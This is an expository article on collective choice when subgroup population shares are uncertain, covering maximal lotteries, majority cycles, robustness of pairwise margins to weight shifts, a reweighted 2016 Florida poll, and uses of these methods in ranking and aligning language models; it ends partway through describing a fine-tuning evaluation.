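# Collective choice when the sizes of population subgroups are uncertain

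## Background: subgroup weights, pairwise margins and maximal lotteries

Collective choice means making one decision from the preferences of many people. Examples include elections, a committee ranking grant applications, and a website ranking products from its visitors' comparisons. Social choice theory, which studies rules for such decisions, usually takes the population as given and counts each voter once. In practice, whoever runs the procedure often has records from several subgroups, such as speakers of different languages, but does not know what share of the affected population each subgroup forms. The mix of people who vote differs from the census, volunteers differ from customers, and populations change.

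The shares of the subgroups are called mixture weights. They are non-negative and sum to one, and a change in them can change the outcome even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a town with two language groups must choose between a library and a swimming pool, and 80 percent of the first group but only 30 percent of the second prefer the library. If the first group forms 45 percent of the town, the library has 52.5 percent support and wins. If it forms 35 percent, support falls to 47.5 percent and the pool wins. The two options tie when the first group forms exactly 40 percent, so an error of a few points in the population estimate can lead the town to build the option that only a minority prefers.

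### Margins, win rates and pooling

The margin of one alternative over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. It runs from -1 to 1. The library's margin over the pool is 0.6 in the first group (0.8 minus 0.2) and -0.4 in the second. The win rate is one half plus half the margin, so a margin of 0.6 means a win rate of 80 percent.

With more than two alternatives, the margins form a margin matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the margin of i over j. The diagonal is zero, and swapping i and j flips the sign of an entry. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates each entry from comparison records as wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. It enters zero for a pair that nobody compared, which treats missing data as a tie.

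A population of several subgroups has a pooled matrix, the weighted sum of the subgroups' own matrices:

M(w) = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₖMₖ

In the town, if w is the first group's share of the population, the library's pooled margin is 0.6w - 0.4(1 - w) = w - 0.4. Adding up raw records can give the wrong margin, because it weights each subgroup by its share of the comparisons on a pair rather than its share of the population. A subgroup that supplied 70 percent of the comparisons on one pair gets a weight of 0.7 on that pair, and its weight on the next pair may be quite different.

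### Majority cycles

A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century Marquis de Condorcet, is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a pairwise majority vote. With two alternatives there is always a Condorcet winner unless the vote ties, but with three there may be none. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with three people choosing a colour. Ana ranks red over blue over green, Bob ranks green over red over blue, and Carla ranks blue over green over red. No colour is a Condorcet winner, because red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one.

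Each person ranks the colours in a consistent order, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Every colour loses one contest, so there is no Condorcet winner. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) explains that this is a problem because, whatever the group selects, a majority wants to replace it and agrees on the replacement.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies which concluded that the Condorcet paradox can occur but is probably not widespread. It also cites simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the time with three alternatives and 59 percent of the time with fifty. Cycles are therefore a minor concern when there are few alternatives but become more serious as the number grows.

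### The maximal lottery

The rule can instead return a lottery, a probability distribution over the alternatives from which the outcome is drawn. Game theory supplies a standard for a good lottery. In the relevant game, two players each name an alternative in secret, and each player's payoff is the margin of their own alternative over the other's. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum, and it is symmetric because both players have the same options and the same payoffs. The game is a device for comparing ways of picking a winner and, as Rivest and Shen point out in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, does not describe what voters do.

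A player may randomise, in which case her mixed strategy is a lottery p over the alternatives. If her opponent uses a lottery q, her expected payoff is the average margin, which is the sum of the matrix entries, each multiplied by the probability that its pair of alternatives is drawn. The guarantee of p is its lowest average margin against any opposing lottery. It is enough to check p against each single alternative, because the margin against q is an average of the margins against the alternatives in q. A maximal lottery is a lottery with the highest guarantee.

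That highest guarantee is always zero. It cannot be more, because the opponent can copy p, and a lottery has an average margin of zero against itself. For every pair, the case where i meets j cancels the case where j meets i. It cannot be less either. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the most that the first player can secure, v, equals the least to which the second can hold her. The players' positions are identical, so the most that the second can secure is also v, and the least to which he can hold her is -v. Hence v equals -v, so v is zero. Some lottery therefore has an average margin of at least zero, and a win rate of at least one half, against every opponent. If a Condorcet winner exists, the only maximal lottery gives it probability 1.

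The one-half figure is an average over both draws and people. After the draw, the group has a single alternative, and if majority preferences form a cycle, a majority would still prefer a different one.

Brandt gives a five-voter cycle small enough to solve by hand. Two voters rank a over b over c, two rank b over c over a, and one ranks c over a over b. So a beats b by three to two, b beats c by four to one, and c beats a by three to two. As shares:

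| Margin of row over column | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | -0.2 |
| b | -0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.2 | -0.6 | 0 |

A, B and C denote the probabilities of a, b and c. The lottery must not lose on average to any single alternative, which gives one condition for each column.

- Against a: 0.2C - 0.2B ≥ 0, so C ≥ B.
- Against b: 0.2A - 0.6C ≥ 0, so A ≥ 3C.
- Against c: 0.6B - 0.2A ≥ 0, so 3B ≥ A.

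Together, these inequalities give A ≥ 3C ≥ 3B ≥ A. The chain starts and ends with A, so A = 3B = 3C. Since the probabilities sum to one, a gets 3/5 and b and c get 1/5 each.

The same algebra shows that, in any three-way cycle, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Alternative a therefore gets 60 percent because b beats c by a wide margin. That margin helps a because only c beats a, and playing c risks a heavy loss to b. On the same ballots, random dictatorship, which picks a voter by lot and adopts that voter's favourite, gives a and b 40 percent each. Borda's rule, which gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival, selects b by six points to a's five.

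The three rankings can also represent three subgroups with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. As long as each weight is below one half, the probability of a is one minus twice the weight of the subgroup that ranks c first. In the same way, the probability of b depends on the subgroup that ranks a first, and the probability of c on the subgroup that ranks b first. Changing a subgroup's weight by one percentage point therefore changes the corresponding probability by two percentage points. Once a subgroup's weight passes one half, its favourite becomes the Condorcet winner and receives probability one, often in a sudden jump.

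Brandl and colleagues concede that using a lottery to choose a US president would be highly controversial. They think lotteries are better suited to small, recurring decisions, such as where a group of coworkers has lunch. The probabilities in a lottery can also be used as shares for dividing time or money, with no random draw.

### From Kreweras to the 2016 characterisation

Germain Kreweras first considered such lotteries in a 1965 paper. He used only the direction of each majority, not its size. In his version, every three-way cycle gives each alternative a probability of one third, and a change in subgroup weights matters only when it reverses a majority.

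Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, arrived at the idea independently and developed it in more detail. He looked for a lottery that society likes at least as well as every other lottery, and showed that the procedure never selects an alternative if everyone prefers some other one. His framework covers both the sizes of majorities and their directions alone. Economists later came to the same game by another route. Laslier, Laffond and Le Breton (1993), in *The bipartisan set of a tournament game*, studied the version in which a player wins if her alternative beats her opponent's, regardless of the margin. They proved that without ties the game has exactly one equilibrium, and named the alternatives that players use in it the bipartisan set. Khalaf and colleagues now apply that name to the top tier of language models, but they also use the sizes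 of the margins.

By 2016, the case for maximal lotteries was mostly a list of attractive properties. That year, Brandl and colleagues showed in *Econometrica* that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two particular requirements.

Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates would both choose a certain lottery, their union must be able to choose it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because a lottery with no negative margin in either electorate's matrix has none in any weighted sum of the two. So if all the subgroups share a maximal lottery, it is maximal for the whole population whatever their sizes. Uncertainty about the sizes can matter only when the subgroups have no maximal lottery in common.

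Composition-consistency restricts how a rule treats variants, which are alternatives that every voter ranks next to each other. If b′ is a variant of b, adding b′ must leave the probabilities of all other alternatives unchanged, and b and b′ must divide b's previous probability in the proportions the rule would use if they were the only two alternatives. Maximal lotteries give all of that probability to whichever variant a majority prefers.

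No deterministic rule of the kind considered meets both requirements. Among rules that return lotteries, only maximal lotteries meet both, given some background conditions such as continuity and a requirement that ties be rare. Random dictatorship and Borda's rule are population-consistent but fail on variants. Cubing every margin before solving the game gives a rule that still handles variants but is not population-consistent, because cubed margins, unlike plain ones, do not average when populations merge.

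### Why the rule has reached language models

People who compare language models mostly collect pairwise judgements, in which a person picks the better of two answers. Public leaderboards usually turn these into a ranking by fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a single strength score. Maximal lotteries avoid two problems with this approach. A single score per system cannot represent a cycle, and, according to Khalaf and colleagues, duplicating a model can shift the ranking.

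In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data, and if each answer's score can be set independently, the fitted rewards rank the answers exactly as Borda's rule would. Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the drawback with five people, two of whom rank red over green over blue and three blue over red over green. A majority likes blue best, but red wins under Borda's rule by seven points to six.

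They then trained copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2b, on 2,048 synthetic comparisons drawn from these preferences. The standard method led the model to answer red almost always, while a method that approximates the maximal lottery led it to answer blue. On the three-colour cycle, the second method produced each colour about a third of the time, while the standard method settled on one arbitrary colour. These results confirm that the theory holds in a training run, but the test had only one question with three possible answers, so it is little evidence about open-ended conversation.

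Their method belongs to a family that Munos, Valko and colleagues introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Instead of learning a reward for each answer, developers learn a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy, meaning a distribution over answers for each prompt, with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. The win rate is one half plus half the margin, so this is the same game that defines the maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues state that the resulting policy is exactly a maximal lottery when the prompt is fixed, the set of answers is finite, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Real training includes such a penalty and approaches the equilibrium by having the model compete with versions of itself. Researchers are still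 working on making that process stable, for instance in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

A "randomly chosen person" must come from some population, so the preference model still contains the mixture weights. Munos and colleagues consider three types of people in nearly equal shares, whose preferences form a cycle over three answers. As the shares shift slightly, the Nash solution shifts slightly, while the reward-based solution flips from one answer to another. They conclude that the Nash solution is less sensitive to the make-up of the population. Their example favors the Nash solution, though, because each type has a preference on only one pair of answers and is indifferent on the other two. Each pooled margin therefore equals the share of a single type, and the cycle survives any change of weights that leaves all three types present. Khalaf and colleagues studied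 subgroups that disagree more fully and found that small shifts in the weights can change the maximal lottery sharply. They proposed robust lotteries to protect against a whole range of weights.

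## How a small change in subgroup weights can change the outcome

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented example of three language models and two subgroups, people who write in English (EN) and people who write in Spanish (ES). In EN, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. The results in ES are the same, except that model 3 beats model 1. Every margin is 0.6.

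### From two margin matrices to one lottery

Let a be the weight of EN, so that ES has weight 1 - a. Model 1 beats model 2 by 0.6 in both subgroups, and model 2 beats model 3 by 0.6 in both, so these two pooled margins are 0.6 whatever the value of a. Only the third contest depends on the weights:

margin of 1 over 3 = 0.6a - 0.6(1 - a) = 0.6(2a - 1)

This is negative when a is below one half and positive when a is above it.

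Below one half, then, the pooled majorities form a cycle: 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. As in the five-voter cycle, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For model 1 that is the margin of 2 over 3, which is 0.6. For model 3 it is the margin of 1 over 2, also 0.6. For model 2 it is the margin of 3 over 1, which is 0.6(1 - 2a). Dividing all three by their sum gives the maximal lottery:

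p = (1, 1 - 2a, 1) / (3 - 2a)

Above one half, model 1 beats both of the others and gets probability 1.

| Weight of EN | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.20 | 0.385 | 0.231 | 0.385 |
| 0.30 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| 0.49 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the lottery changes smoothly. Model 2 loses about six points of probability, which are split equally between the other two models. Everywhere below one half, changing the weight by one point moves at most one point of probability. But between 0.49 and 0.51, model 3's probability drops from almost one half to zero. At exactly one half, models 1 and 3 tie, and any lottery that gives model 1 at least half the probability and model 3 the rest is maximal.

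Khalaf and colleagues draw the lotteries for two nearby values of a and point out that the lottery changes even though no majority has changed direction. In this example, however, the lottery changes only gradually until a majority reverses. It can change quickly without a reversal only if the margins in the cycle are small. For example, if a change of weights turns the three margins around a cycle from 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 into 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, every majority keeps its direction, but one alternative's probability falls from 60 to 20 percent and another's rises from 20 to 60. Moving two percentage points of weight can cause this change if the subgroups' margins differ by 1.0 on two of the pairs.

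The ES matrix is also more extreme than any ranked ballots could produce. A voter with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so the margins around a cycle average at most one third when ballots are ranked. Larger margins can arise when people judge pairs of answers to different prompts, as they do on the chatbot sites. This doesn't affect the lottery, which depends only on the ratios of the margins. If the margins were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the table above would be the same and the jump would still occur at one half.

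### What the jump costs

Misjudging the subgroup weights slightly can shift a model's probability by fifty points, but the error only slightly lowers the guaranteed win rate in the population as a whole. Suppose the organiser of a leaderboard estimates that EN has weight 0.49 and adopts the lottery (0.495, 0.01, 0.495), when the true weight is 0.51. The strongest opponent is then model 1. Model 2 loses to it by 0.6 but is drawn only one time in a hundred, while model 3 is drawn about half the time but loses by only 0.012. Each contributes about -0.006 to the average margin, for a total of about -0.012. The guaranteed win rate is therefore 49.4 percent, where the correct choice would have secured 50. The opposite mistake, choosing model 1 for certain when EN has weight 0.49, also lowers the guaranteed win rate by 0.6 percentage points, this time against model 3.

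Small errors in the weights always have a limited cost of this kind, as Khalaf and colleagues prove in an appendix. Take any fixed lottery and any opponent, and let g₁, g₂, … gₖ be the lottery's average margins over that opponent in each of the subgroups. In a population with weights w, the average margin is

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ

If the weights change from w to v, this sum changes by

(v₁ - w₁)g₁ + (v₂ - w₂)g₂ + … + (vₖ - wₖ)gₖ

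Each g lies between -1 and 1, so the lottery's margin over any opponent changes by at most D = |v₁ - w₁| + … + |vₖ - wₖ|. If its guarantee was G under the old weights, its margin over each opponent is at least G - D under the new ones, so its guarantee is also at least G - D. Exchanging v and w shows that the guarantee cannot rise by more than D either.

Moving two points of weight from ES to EN changes two weights by 0.02 each, so D is 0.04. A win rate changes by half as much as a margin, so the guaranteed win rate changes by at most the share of the population that has moved, here two percentage points. The actual loss was smaller because the change depends only on differences between subgroups. The weight changes sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every g has no effect on the change. The margin can therefore change by at most the share moved times the gap between the highest and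 lowest g. In the example that gap is about 0.59, and multiplying it by 0.02 gives the loss of 0.012.

Khalaf and colleagues call maximal lotteries "brittle" to shifts in the mix of prompts or annotators. A small shift can indeed change the selected lottery a lot, but it changes the lottery's guarantee only slightly. If two nearby populations have very different maximal lotteries, each lottery is almost as good as the other in both populations. A decision-maker who cares only about the pooled win rate can therefore tolerate a census error of two percentage points.

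Large errors in the weights can do more harm. If the organiser picks model 1 assuming that EN has weight 0.51, but everyone affected belongs to ES, model 1 wins only 20 percent of the time against model 3. That is thirty percentage points below the win rate a correct choice would have guaranteed.

The pooled guaranteed win rate barely changes at the jump, but the rate within each subgroup changes substantially. Under the lottery for a weight of 0.49, the guaranteed win rate is about 35 percent whether EN or ES does the judging. When model 1 takes all the probability, the rate rises to 50 percent in EN and falls to 20 percent in ES. A robust lottery could keep both at 40 percent. The change also matters to the developer of model 3, whose model goes from being chosen in half the draws to none.

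A stable choice is not necessarily a good one. Borda's rule, applied to the same margins, adds up each model's margins over its rivals. The totals are 1.2a for model 1, zero for model 2 and -1.2a for model 3, so model 1 wins at every positive value of a, and we can identify it as the winner without knowing the weights. But when EN has weight 0.2, model 3 beats model 1 by 0.36, and model 1's guaranteed win rate is 32 percent.

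### Which pairwise results hold across a range of weights

Often the organiser has a range for the weights but no single reliable estimate. A sensible first step is to find the pairwise results that hold throughout the range, since further work on the population estimate cannot change them. This only requires checking the corners of the range. A pooled margin is linear in the weights, so it changes at a constant rate as the weights move in a straight line from one mix to another, and its lowest and highest values occur at corners.

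With two subgroups there are only two corners. If the weight of EN lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the margins of model 1 over model 2 and of model 2 over model 3 are both 0.6 at each corner, so both results hold for every weight in that range. The margin of model 1 over model 3 is -0.24 at one corner and 0.12 at the other, so which of those two models wins depends on the exact weight.

With more subgroups, the set of possible weights has more corners, but the lowest overall margin can be found without listing them. When each weight has its own range, the lowest overall margin comes from setting every weight to its minimum, then giving the remaining weight to the subgroup with the lowest margin, up to its maximum, then to the subgroup with the next lowest, and so on. Suppose x's margin over y is 0.5, 0.1 and -0.3 in three subgroups, whose weights lie between 0.3 and 0.5, between 0.2 and 0.4, and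 between 0.2 and 0.4. The minimum weights add up to 0.7. Of the remaining 0.3, 0.2 goes to the third subgroup and 0.1 to the second, which makes the weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The lowest overall margin is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 - 0.12 = 0.06, which is positive, so x beats y throughout the range.

The organiser may instead have reference weights, the single best guess, together with a radius rho, the largest share of total weight that might move between subgroups. The worst case then moves the share rho from the subgroup where the margin is highest to the one where it is lowest. As long as no subgroup's reference weight is smaller than rho, this gives a formula that Khalaf and colleagues derive for lotteries in general:

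lowest margin = reference margin - rho × (highest subgroup margin - lowest subgroup margin)

In the town choosing between a library and a pool, the gap is 1.0. With the first language group at 45 percent, the library leads by 0.05, so it still wins if the weights shift by less than five points. When subgroups agree on a contest, the gap is small and the weights hardly matter. In the chatbot votes that Khalaf and colleagues analysed, language groups often disagree even about which of two models is better, so the test would leave some contests undecided.

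Testing pairs one at a time can miss a change in the maximal lottery, which may change even when no majority can reverse, as it did between weights of 0.2 and 0.3. It also treats the uncertain contests as independent, although a single set of weights decides them all. Suppose x beats y only when the first of two subgroups has more than 60 percent of the weight, and beats z only when that subgroup has less than 40 percent. Then x can beat either y or z, but not both in the same population.

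### Possible and necessary winners

Computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting rules, has two terms for this kind of uncertainty. A possible winner is an alternative that wins in at least one of the situations under consideration, and a necessary winner is one that wins in all of them. Most of this work takes the voters as given and treats their rankings as incomplete. In *The Possible Winner Problem with Uncertain Weights* (2012), Baumeister, Roos and colleagues instead assumed that every ranking is known but some voters' weights are not, and asked whether any assignment of weights makes a given alternative win. One of their examples is a shareholders' meeting where everybody's preferences are common knowledge but nobody is sure who owns how many shares. Another is a university league table in which the chair chooses the weight of each criterion, and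 could perhaps use those weights to put a favoured university first.

The answer depends on the voting rule and on whether weights must be whole numbers. Population shares can be fractions, and the results for fractional weights are mostly encouraging. Under Borda's rule, or any other rule that awards points by position, the difference between two alternatives' scores is linear in the weights. The requirement that c score at least as much as every rival is therefore a set of linear inequalities, one per rival, and the ranges of the weights add a few more. Standard linear programming software quickly finds weights that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. The same technique works for plurality with a runoff, where one checks for each rival whether some weights send c and that rival into the second round and let c win it.

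It does not cover Copeland's rule or ranked pairs. Copeland's rule counts how many pairwise contests each alternative wins. A narrow win counts as much as a large one, so the score is not a weighted sum of contributions from individual voters. Ranked pairs accepts majority results from largest to smallest and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Baumeister and colleagues showed that with whole-number weights the problem is NP-complete for both rules, which means that a fast method for all cases would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. They left the case of fractional weights open for both rules.

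Such results describe the worst case as the problem grows, and small problems can still be manageable. With two subgroups, each pairwise margin crosses zero at most once as weight moves from one subgroup to the other. Ten alternatives make 45 pairs, so majorities can reverse at no more than 45 weights. An analyst can find every possible Copeland winner by testing those weights and one point in each interval between them.

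Baumeister and colleagues mention the reverse problem, whether some weights can prevent an alternative from winning, but do not study it. For Borda's rule, the argument about corners implies that an alternative is a necessary winner if and only if its score is at least as high as each rival's at every corner of the range. One can check each rival separately. By this test, model 1 is a necessary winner in the EN/ES example, whatever the range.

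For lotteries, the natural counterpart is to ask which alternatives receive positive probability. If the weight of EN is between 0.4 and 0.6, model 1 receives at least 45 percent at every weight, while models 2 and 3 receive positive probability only at some weights. Determining this is harder in general because the probabilities and the weights are both unknown, and the conditions for a maximal lottery multiply one by the other, so the conditions are no longer linear.

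Another approach is to record which contests are open and let each go either way. *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments* gives fast methods for doing this with Condorcet winners, Borda's rule and a rule that compares worst pairwise results, but again not with ranked pairs. When weights are uncertain, this approach includes combinations of results that no population could produce, so it may list too many possible winners. It does not miss any, and an alternative that wins under every combination is certain to win under any of the possible weights.

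Later work extended the analysis of uncertain weights to more rules, including veto with a runoff. The longer version, *The possible winner with uncertain weights problem* (Baumeister, Neveling and colleagues, 2023), is also a chapter of Weishaupt's doctoral thesis, *Deciding the Uncertain* (2022). The thesis suggests basing the ranges on pre-election polls, from which an analyst could estimate likely weights for each kind of voter.

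Classifying alternatives only by whether they can win is still crude, because an alternative that wins in a thousandth of the range and one that wins in nearly all of it both count as possible winners. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (2014) still assumes that preferences are known and only the set of participants is uncertain, but it studies each candidate's chance of victory. Finding that chance amounts to counting the combinations of participants that elect the candidate, and it requires a judgment about how likely each combination is, which a range does not provide.

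### Five estimates from one Florida poll

Pollsters face the weighting problem every time they publish a poll. In September 2016, Nate Cohn of the New York Times sent four outside teams the raw data from a Florida poll and asked each to estimate the margin between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The newspaper and Siena College had interviewed 867 likely voters for the poll between September 10 and 14. Andrew Gelman, a statistician on one of the teams, lists the results in *Trump +1 in Florida* (2016).

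| Analysts | Estimated lead |
|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton +4 |
| Franklin | Clinton +3 |
| Ruffini | Clinton +1 |
| New York Times and Siena College | Clinton +1 |
| Corbett-Davies, Rothschild and Gelman | Trump +1 |

All five used the same respondents' answers, so chance in who was sampled cannot explain the spread. They differed in how they adjusted the sample to match the electorate and, as HuffPost noted, in how they decided who was likely to vote. Siena's published margin of error of 3.3 points does not include differences caused by these choices.

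Gelman's team estimated support within many small categories of voter and then weighted each category by its expected share of the electorate. Gelman says they put Trump ahead mainly because they included party registration in the categories. The sample had a larger share of registered Democrats than the team expected in the electorate, based on the 2012 electorate and allowing for changes since. The team used registration partly because it was convenient, since the pollster had drawn the sample from registration lists and election records showed how many voters were registered with each party. They considered also adjusting for the party people said they identified with, but decided against the extra work.

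The tables in Siena College's *New York Times Upshot* poll (2016) show why party shares matter. On favourability, a rough stand-in for voting intention, Clinton led Trump by only 40 percent to 39. She led 77 to 5 among Democrats and trailed 9 to 80 among Republicans, so her margin was 143 points higher among Democrats. By the formula above, moving one percent of the electorate from the Democrats to the Republicans would cut her overall lead by 1.4 points, which is more than the whole lead.

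Gelman warned against making too much of the disagreement. A range of five points across the five estimates corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points in the lead, and so only about one point in each candidate's share. As in the EN/ES example, a small change in measured support changed who was leading. *Accuracy of 2016 Polls* (2016) records that Trump went on to win Florida by 1.19 points, almost exactly the figure from Gelman's team. But one result eight weeks later is weak evidence that their weights were the best, since opinion may have shifted in the meantime and a sample of 867 could easily be off by more than that margin.

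Weights can matter much more when turnout is low and hard to predict. In *All polls are models now*, Morris (2026) reanalysed one pollster's interviews for an August primary in Wisconsin, using voter files to establish who votes in such elections. The new weights reduced the error on the margin from about 24 points in the raw data to about 10. The remaining error may come from differences between actual turnout and the files. It may also come from respondents who do not vote like other members of their subgroup. In that case, the subgroup margins are wrong, and no choice of subgroup weights is guaranteed to correct the error.

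## The case for deciding for one estimated population

The simplest response to uncertain weights is to estimate them, pool the subgroups using those estimates, and apply an ordinary rule such as majority vote or the maximal lottery. Pollsters do much the same when they choose one model of the electorate.

### Counting each person once

If everyone counts once, the sizes of the subgroups determine their weights. In a population of 800 people who write in English (EN) and 200 who write in Spanish (ES), sorting people into subgroups before adding up their preferences cannot change the total, so the weights have to be 0.8 and 0.2. Any other weights make some people count for more than others. If each subgroup had a weight of 0.5, each ES member would count as 2.5 people and each EN member as 0.625, so an ES member would count four times as much as an EN member.

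Voting theory usually treats all voters identically. Brandl and colleagues, for example, describe an electorate only by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. They also point out that maximal lotteries maximise a kind of total welfare. A voter scores 1 if she prefers the chosen alternative to the opponent's, -1 if she prefers the opponent's, and 0 if the two are the same. The average score is the margin.

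A rule that guards against a range of possible populations also departs from counting everyone equally, though less obviously. It may reject the alternative that most people want because that alternative would lose in some other population, so the majority may be outvoted by people who do not exist. This objection is strong when the subgroups' shares are known or nearly so, but acting on an estimate when they are uncertain needs a further argument.

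### Why the average weights can be enough

Suppose the chooser can assign probabilities to the possible weights. As before, let g₁, …, gₖ be a fixed lottery's margins over a fixed opponent in the subgroups. Writing E for the average over the chooser's probabilities:

margin at weights w = w₁g₁ + … + wₖgₖ

expected margin = E[w₁]g₁ + … + E[wₖ]gₖ

expected margin = margin at the mean weights

The choice depends on the average of the possible weights, not on their spread. In the town choosing between a library and a pool, the library's margin is w - 0.4, where w is the first language group's share. If that share is equally likely to be 35 or 55 percent, the margin is either -0.05 or 0.15. The average is 0.05, the same as the margin at 45 percent. Someone who is certain the share is 45 percent and someone who is very unsure but whose average is 45 percent should therefore both build the library.

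The argument assumes that the size of a margin matters as well as its direction. Suppose the share is 35 percent with probability 0.7 and 60 percent with probability 0.3. The mean is 42.5 percent, so the library is still ahead by 0.025 in expectation, although there is a 70 percent chance that most residents prefer the pool. The library satisfies more residents on average because its margin is large when it wins. Anyone who wants to count people equally should accept that result, but a mayor who fears opposing the majority may not.

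It also assumes that the subgroups' margins do not vary with their weights. If Spanish speakers visit a website in large numbers only when they have come to like model 3, their weight and their margin for model 3 rise together, and multiplying the average weight by the average margin no longer gives the average of their product.

The more serious limit concerns the opponent, whose choice may come before or after the weights become known. An opponent named beforehand also faces only average margins, so the maximal lottery for the mean weights keeps its guarantee of zero. An opponent named afterwards can give a different reply to each population, and so does at least as well as one who must use the same reply for all of them. Hence:

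expected guarantee ≤ guarantee at the mean weights

In the EN/ES example, if the weight of EN is 0.3 or 0.8 with equal probability, the mean is 0.55, and the maximal lottery at that weight picks model 1 for certain. At 0.8, no model beats model 1, so its guaranteed win rate is 50 percent. At 0.3, model 3 beats it by 0.24, so the rate falls to 38 percent. The average is 44 percent, six points below the 50 percent guaranteed at the mean weight.

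Hedging helps only a little here. The best lottery puts five sixths of the probability on model 1 and one sixth on model 2, and it guarantees 45 percent at either weight. Model 2 never beats model 1, but it beats model 3, the opponent model 1 does worst against. The gain is larger when the uncertainty is wider. If there is a 51 percent chance that everyone belongs to EN and a 49 percent chance that everyone belongs to ES, model 1 averages about 35 percent, while a lottery with two thirds on model 1 and one third on model 2 guarantees 40 percent.

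The mean is therefore enough for a committee deciding whether to replace an existing policy, because the option to beat is already fixed. A company needs more than the mean if its competitors will see who its users turn out to be and then pick the rival those users like best. Even then, hedging gains little when the estimate is precise, because small changes in the weights change the guarantee only slightly.

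### Correcting a skewed sample

Better measurement can tighten the estimate. The standard method for an unrepresentative sample is post-stratification, which Gelman's team used on the Florida poll: average the results in separate cells, such as age groups, using each cell's share of the population. Suppose 1,000 people compare x and y:

| Age | Respondents | Share of population | Prefer x |
|---|---|---|---|
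| Under 40 | 700 | 40% | 60% |
| 40 and over | 300 | 60% | 40% |

In the raw sample, 420 younger and 120 older respondents prefer x, so x wins with 54 percent. After correction, x has 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48 percent and loses. The correction counts each younger respondent as 0.57 of a person and each older one as two.

The correction makes the estimate noisier, because it relies heavily on 300 people. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 700, so the weighted survey is about as precise as an ideal sample of 700. Real surveys have similar losses. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants. Weighting by age and education left an effective sample of about 1,800, and adding industry reduced it to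 about 1,300.

Post-stratification requires known population shares, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) states when it applies the method to web pages. It also requires the respondents in each cell to resemble the people in that cell who did not respond. If researchers draw people or items at random within each cell, this resemblance holds by design, and *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) shows that the weighted average is then unbiased even when some cells are heavily over-sampled. With volunteers, researchers have to assume the resemblance and cannot use a census to check it.

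Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used the method to rank 28 language models. Their 23,404 participants in the US and UK each talked to two anonymous models at once and chose between them. The statistical model gives every language model a base skill, plus adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. A language model's score for the whole population is its base skill plus its average adjustments, weighted by census shares. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best.

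This is close to pooling margins, but averaging skills first can give a slightly different answer because win rates are not a linear function of skill. The method also adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it cannot detect a preference peculiar to, say, older Black conservatives beyond what those adjustments predict.

### Training on a representative panel

Researchers can apply the same correction before training a language model. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) took comparisons from PRISM, a public dataset that records the demographics of the people who rated the answers. They wanted to represent US adults, but the dataset's 1,394 usable raters do not match that population. To correct for this, they used sortition, the lottery with demographic quotas that fills seats in citizens' assemblies. Each possible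 panel had 145 raters and had to come close to US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. Their algorithm finds a lottery over such panels that makes the smallest of the raters' chances of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

For the "hard panel", the researchers drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons, with each member counting equally however many comparisons she had made. For the "soft panel", they kept all the raters and weighted each by her probability of being drawn. The two schemes agree on average. If Lᵢ is the training loss on person i's comparisons and πᵢ is her selection probability, the hard panel's loss, averaged over all possible draws, is

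(π₁L₁ + … + πₙLₙ) / 145

which is exactly the soft panel's loss.

Sana and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, in four ways: on the hard panel, on the soft panel, on the full pool without weights, and on 230 raters whom PRISM marks as a representative US sample. They evaluated these four models and the original Llama against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to every question five times, in shuffled order.

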